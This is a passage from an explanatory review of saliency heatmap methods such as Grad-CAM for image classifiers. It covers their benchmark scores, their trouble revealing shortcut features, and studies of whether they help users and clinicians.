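| Grad-CAM, energy inside outline | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad, energy inside outline | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The peak of the Grad-CAM map for Swin-B fell inside the box every time, but only about half of the map's total value lay on the object. No method put more than 60% of its map's total value inside the objects' outlines on any network. The perfect pointing scores mainly reflect how large and central the boxes are.

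The ranking of methods also differed between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 in the pointing game (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones). On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM scored below random points. Nishankar and colleagues found that the strength of the final features varied less across the image in EfficientViT than in Swin, which they attribute to the linear attention. Attention rollout, which did well on the wafers, scored 0.64 on ViT-B/16, barely above chance.

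The networks differ in design and in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't fully separate the effects of the two. It also takes the absolute value of every map before scoring, so it counts evidence against a class as evidence for it.

One of the benchmark's faithfulness scores, faithfulness correlation, was useless for ranking methods. It is computed by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether sets with higher heatmap values cause larger changes in the output. All the average scores were between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no difference between methods. Each image's score was a correlation over only 20 trials, and each trial removed less than half a percent of the pixels. The scores had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25, close to the roughly 0.23 expected from correlating unrelated numbers over 20 trials. More trials or larger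 sets of pixels might reveal differences between methods.

### Larger networks don't reliably give better-located maps

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether scaling up a network improves localisation. They used 11 networks with 6.9 to 302.8 million parameters, five explanation methods and three datasets: photographs of pets, chest X-rays with COVID-19 infections, and chest X-rays with a collapsed lung. They trained every network with three random seeds.

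Relevance rank accuracy adjusts to the size of the object. If the outline contains 700 pixels, the score is the share of the map's 700 highest-valued pixels that lie inside it. Dual-polarity precision also gives credit for negative values outside the outline.

In most statistical comparisons, smaller networks matched or beat deeper and larger ones. Pretraining usually improved predictions but didn't consistently improve localisation. Some networks predicted well although their localisation precision was close to zero.

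The evidence is strongest for the convolutional networks, where Cedro and Chlebus compared several depths of the same design. For the transformers, they may have computed Grad-CAM at a layer where the patch gradients are zero. Their results also don't show that explanations of larger networks are less faithful. A larger network may rely more on an object's surroundings, which would lower the localisation score of a faithful map.

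### Heatmaps and radiologists on chest X-rays

The best-known medical comparison is the CheXlocalize benchmark, which Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, they tested how well seven heatmap methods could locate ten common conditions on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports that all seven consistently did worse than radiologists. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study with Saporta and Matthew Lungren, called the maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

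The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that the researchers suspected coarse maps were one cause. They enlarged maps of 14 × 14 cells to fit X-rays of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each cell covered a square about 143 pixels wide, too large to trace a small finding. The networks may also have used signs outside the area that radiologists would mark. The gap is good evidence against using these heatmaps to outline disease, but it doesn't show how much of the error came from the maps and how much from the networks.

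The 2026 results from Cedro and Chlebus suggest that larger networks won't close this gap by themselves. Small findings remain especially difficult. In their collapsed-lung dataset, the marked area averages only 1.4% of the image, or about 700 pixels at the resolution they used. One cell of a standard ResNet's last feature map covers about 1,000 pixels, so even a Grad-CAM map with a single bright cell would highlight more than the finding. Ranking the pixels randomly would give a relevance rank accuracy of about 0.014.

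Researchers still use CheXlocalize to test new designs. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) compares the maps from its own patch-based network with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM maps from another network, EfficientNet-B0. This comparison changes both the network and the explanation method, so a better score would support choosing the new system as a whole but wouldn't show which change was responsible.

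### Why the rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Deletion tests whether a map highlights the pixels the network can't do without, insertion tests whether it highlights pixels that are enough for the prediction, and localisation tests whether it highlights the object. A map can do well on one test and poorly on the others, as rollout did on the product photographs.

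Scores also depend on whether a method uses the class being explained. Poolpol and colleagues made versions of the class-specific methods that averaged the maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score, where lower is better, rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413. In this study, Grad-CAM's advantage over rollout therefore came from class information that rollout doesn't use. Comparing the two is still fair if the user wants to explain a particular class, but it doesn't show that gradients trace information through the network better than attention does.

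A ranking of heatmap methods on one network may not hold for another with the same architecture, because training also affects the ranking. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* included two transformers with the same design, one trained on class labels and the other, CLIP, on images with captions. Grad-CAM ranked first overall on the first network. On CLIP, the best method was occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time and records how much the output falls.

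### What to ask of a claimed improvement

A paper that introduces a heatmap method usually reports that it beats earlier ones on some of these scores. Readers should look for several things before accepting the claim:

- **A random order and a trivial map on the same network.** For localisation, a fixed blob in the middle of the image is a useful comparison, since photographed objects tend to be near the centre. Without such a baseline, Grad-CAM's 0.492 on the wafers might have looked respectable.
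- **Results with at least two kinds of filling.** If the order of the methods changes with the filling, the paper has shown an advantage only under one procedure.
- **Deletion and insertion scores for the same images.** A gain on only one of them may still be useful, but the claim should be limited to that question.
- **The same network for every method, then a repeat on other networks.** The first shows that the explanation method caused the gain, and the second shows how widely it applies.
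- **Separate evidence of what the network uses, if the claim rests on localisation.** Testers can plant a known cue in the training images or block part of the input.
- **The spread across images, as well as the average.** Nishankar and colleagues measured how much Grad-CAM++ maps on ViT-B/16 changed when the image changed slightly. Over 100 images the mean was 18.1, but the median was only 2.0, because a few images had extreme values of up to 523.

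A difference of 0.01 in deletion score is a weak reason to prefer one method to another, because the choice of filling for deleted pixels produced larger differences in the breast MRI study.

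## What people learn from heatmaps

A heatmap can do well on deletion and localisation tests without helping the person who looks at it. To test whether a map helps, researchers give people a task, such as predicting a network's answers or diagnosing a patient, and measure whether they do it better with the map. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 such studies. Some found benefits, more found no effect, and others found that people did worse with a map.

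### Naming the class and choosing the better network

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two user studies for the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, both with paid workers recruited online. In the first, 43 workers saw maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object, and had to say which of the two classes each map was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with DeconvNet and 44.44% with guided backpropagation.

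Workers guessing between two classes would be right 50% of the time, so the guided backpropagation maps gave them no usable information about the class. This fits the other evidence that these maps hardly change from one class to another. Workers did better with Guided Grad-CAM, but only 11 percentage points better than guessing.

In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, on photographs that both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive scores meaning that VGG-16 seemed more reliable. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

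The networks' answers were identical, so the workers' preference must have come from the maps. But the workers may just have preferred the tidier pictures. Guided backpropagation partly redraws the image, and it still produced most of the effect. The study doesn't show that people would choose correctly if the worse network had the clearer maps.

### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to investigate a biased classifier. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each word. The network did well on other images from the search engine, but its accuracy was only 82% on a separate test set.

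The network was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and its Grad-CAM maps were bright on people's faces and hair. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A network that labelled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right on about 86% of these images.

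The researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It was then 90% accurate on a more balanced test set.

The maps prompted a useful investigation, but they didn't identify gender as the cause, because glasses, surgical caps and masks would also be on or near the face. The evidence for gender came from the pattern of errors, the count of the training images and the improvement after retraining. It is unclear how much the maps contributed, because nobody tested whether someone who saw only the misclassified photographs would also have suspected gender.

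### Finding a shortcut without knowing what to look for

Gender in the search results is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut they haven't been told about.

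They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. One was a hospital tag that appeared only on images from one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. Others were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check that a network relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on it if the network then assigned more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class.

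The researchers then compared the heatmaps of images containing the tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity between the heatmaps and the ideal map (1 means identical) for networks that relied on the tag and networks that did not.

| Method | Hands, tag used | Hands, tag not used | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
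| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag about as clearly whether or not the network relied on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it as a shortcut. All four methods were also poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a map to highlight.

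Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings. TCAV measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, and influence functions find the training images that most affected an output.

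| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the network with the shortcut a 3, one point lower than people who saw no explanation. The maps made them less confident in the network but did not lead them to reject it. Only the group that received both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected it.

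The study did not test Grad-CAM or any other CAM method, so its results may not apply to them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation on this task. However, a person may not notice a measurable difference between two sets of maps, especially with only one network to inspect.

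Adebayo and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to check a specific suspicion, by choosing images that contain the suspected shortcut, such as a tag, and computing the maps for the class associated with it. The maps can mark a tag that the network ignores, so it makes sense to remove the tag as well and see whether the network's answer changes.

### Predicting the network's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that people who understand a network should be able to predict its answers to new images. They recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to one task and one kind of map. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and the maps, then predicted its answers to seven new images without maps.

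One control group saw only the answers. Another saw maps of where people tend to look, which don't depend on the classifier. The second group tested whether any coloured overlay would help, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

There were three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families whose leaves cannot be told apart by shape.
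- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to predict when.

The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, combined over the three sessions. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
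| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Class saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated eye-catching areas | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. In the last session, people who had seen its maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. Class saliency helped little there but was among the best methods for leaves, possibly because the useful details, such as veins and edges, are too fine for Grad-CAM's grid. No method helped with the foxes.

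Misclassified images may explain why the first result differs from what Adebayo and colleagues found, although nobody told Colin's participants about the snow either. The network had misclassified half of the images they saw, so they could see a husky labelled as a wolf beside a map that marked the snow. A person who inspects a network only on images it classifies correctly would not get this help.

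Colin and colleagues also found that deletion scores did not predict which maps would be useful. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores.

### Where and what

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows where the important part of an image is but not what about it mattered. If the ears are bright, the network may have used their size, outline or colour. Snow and grass look so different that the location alone suggests the reason, but the ears of two kinds of fox look too similar for that.

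To test this, they measured how similar the two classes' highlighted areas looked in each task. The maps helped less in tasks where the areas looked more similar. This supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

A simple example shows how one heatmap can fit two different reasons. Suppose two networks both classify a photograph as a kit fox, a small fox with very large ears. One has a feature map for large ears, and the other has one for pale ears. Each has a single active cell, on the ears:

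| Network | Ear cell in the original photograph | Ear cell after darkening the ears |
|---|---|---|
| Uses large ears | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Uses pale ears | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 × 2 = 0 |

Each product is the feature's value times its weight for "kit fox". Both networks have a value of 6 on the ears and 0 everywhere else, so their CAM heatmaps are identical. A viewer who knows that kit foxes have large ears will probably assume that both networks used ear size, but the second one didn't. The viewer can see the difference by darkening the ears without changing their shape and running both networks again.

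People often make this mistake because they fill in the missing reason from their own knowledge. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reports that heatmaps led people to misjudge which features mattered and did not always help them tell whether a network had relied on the intended ones.

### Comparing Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of map using people's performance, their opinions and mathematical scores. One of the three, LIME, hides parts of an image at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the network's output. The analysis covered 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of map.

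For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with maps from ResNet-50. They estimated the network's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
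| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM. They also made better predictions about single photographs with it than with LIME, but its lead over guided backpropagation on this task could be due to chance. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM helped people most even though guided backpropagation was best on four of the seven mathematical scores.

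Kares and colleagues also checked whether better-scoring maps went with better estimates within each group. They did in two of the three groups when maps were scored by deletion or by the share of the map inside the box. For several other scores, better-scoring maps went with worse estimates. With LIME, for example, people made larger errors on classes whose maps had better insertion scores. These associations are uncertain because each rests on only 12 classes and the analysis did not account for some classes being harder to judge than others.

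The experiment had no group without maps, so it shows which map was best but not whether any map helped. ResNet-50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the photographs in the study were typical, the participants would have made fewer mistakes by always predicting that the network would be right.

### Experiments with clinicians

Medical studies can measure whether a heatmap leads to better diagnoses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heatmaps or related methods. The studies were generally small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 as having a high risk of bias.

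Of the 34 studies that measured decisions directly, 23 reported an improvement. But this count includes comparisons with clinicians who had no AI assistance, so the improvement may come from the AI's answer rather than the map.

A study of 35 neurosurgeons measured the effect of an AI's prediction separately from that of a heatmap. The surgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the map changed for the worse.

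Heatmaps also added little in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a small study of suspicious findings in breast images. Accuracy rose by 2.8% when radiologists saw a heatmap together with the AI's level of certainty, but not when they saw the heatmap alone. The radiologists found the maps unintuitive because the maps mostly marked the tumour's border with the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists looked at features of the tumour itself.

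#### A map before the diagnosis

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a heatmap before people knew what the AI had concluded. They showed X-rays of arms and hands to 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students. Participants decided whether each image showed an abnormality, saw a Grad-CAM map and decided again. After seeing all the images from an examination, they learned the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The researchers deliberately used a network that did poorly on clinical images, and it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

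| Accuracy (%) | No AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2 | 52.8 | 60.6 |
| AI correct | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| AI wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |

The heatmap made no difference when the AI was correct. On examinations that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell from 65.85% to 57.62% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.35% after the diagnosis. Students said they had changed their minds after 23.5% of the heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers.

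One likely reason is that participants did not know which answer the map was explaining. A bright area on a wrist doesn't show whether the network found a fracture there or judged the bone normal. However, the steps always came in the same order, so some of the changes may have come from looking at the image a second time. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones.

#### Accepting wrong advice

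A heatmap would be especially valuable if it helped clinicians notice the AI's mistakes. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists consulted the heatmap frequently, often before looking at the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they still misdiagnosed the case 72% of the time, and the error did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. Ud Din and colleagues note that the researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty heatmap method can't explain the result.

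In a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure, explanations also did not help them recognise that an AI was biased. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received biased predictions with explanations. The fall shows that the biased predictions did harm, but not necessarily that the explanations did.

Extra information can make people less accurate. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found that high confidence scores made 28 healthcare professionals trust a breast cancer system more but rely on it too much, which reduced their accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues describe a related experiment by the same researchers in which adding maps of the tumour's location lowered accuracy compared with the simplest version of the system.

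Some studies support marking a location. Prinster and colleagues (2024), as described in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), found that radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice when they were given explanations of features in the image than when they were given comparisons to typical examples. Receptiveness is useful only when the advice is right, so studies should report results for correct and incorrect advice separately. Only six of the 51 studies in the 2026 review directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's errors. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

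#### Trust

Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. But poor maps can reduce trust. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heatmaps from a network that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the maps were too broad and marked the wrong places. Five said they fully distrusted the network, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

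Less trust is sometimes better. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, average trust fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5, among both students and radiographers. The drop was appropriate, because the network was wrong on nine of 21 examinations.

#### Explanations that give clinicians something to check

The two studies that found a safety benefit did not rely on a heatmap alone. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such explanations work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted area. Both studies were small, with 10 and 16 clinicians.

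Two eye-tracking studies also suggest that more specific explanations can help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed moles and melanomas with an AI that gave detailed explanations in dermatological terms. Their balanced accuracy, which gives both diagnoses equal weight, was 2.8 percentage points higher than with an AI that gave no explanation. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* found that people reading chest X-rays looked back and forth between the AI's output and the image more often when the AI was wrong, especially with an explanation they could check. They also rejected wrong advice somewhat more often with these explanations, but the paper reports this only as background to the eye-tracking results.
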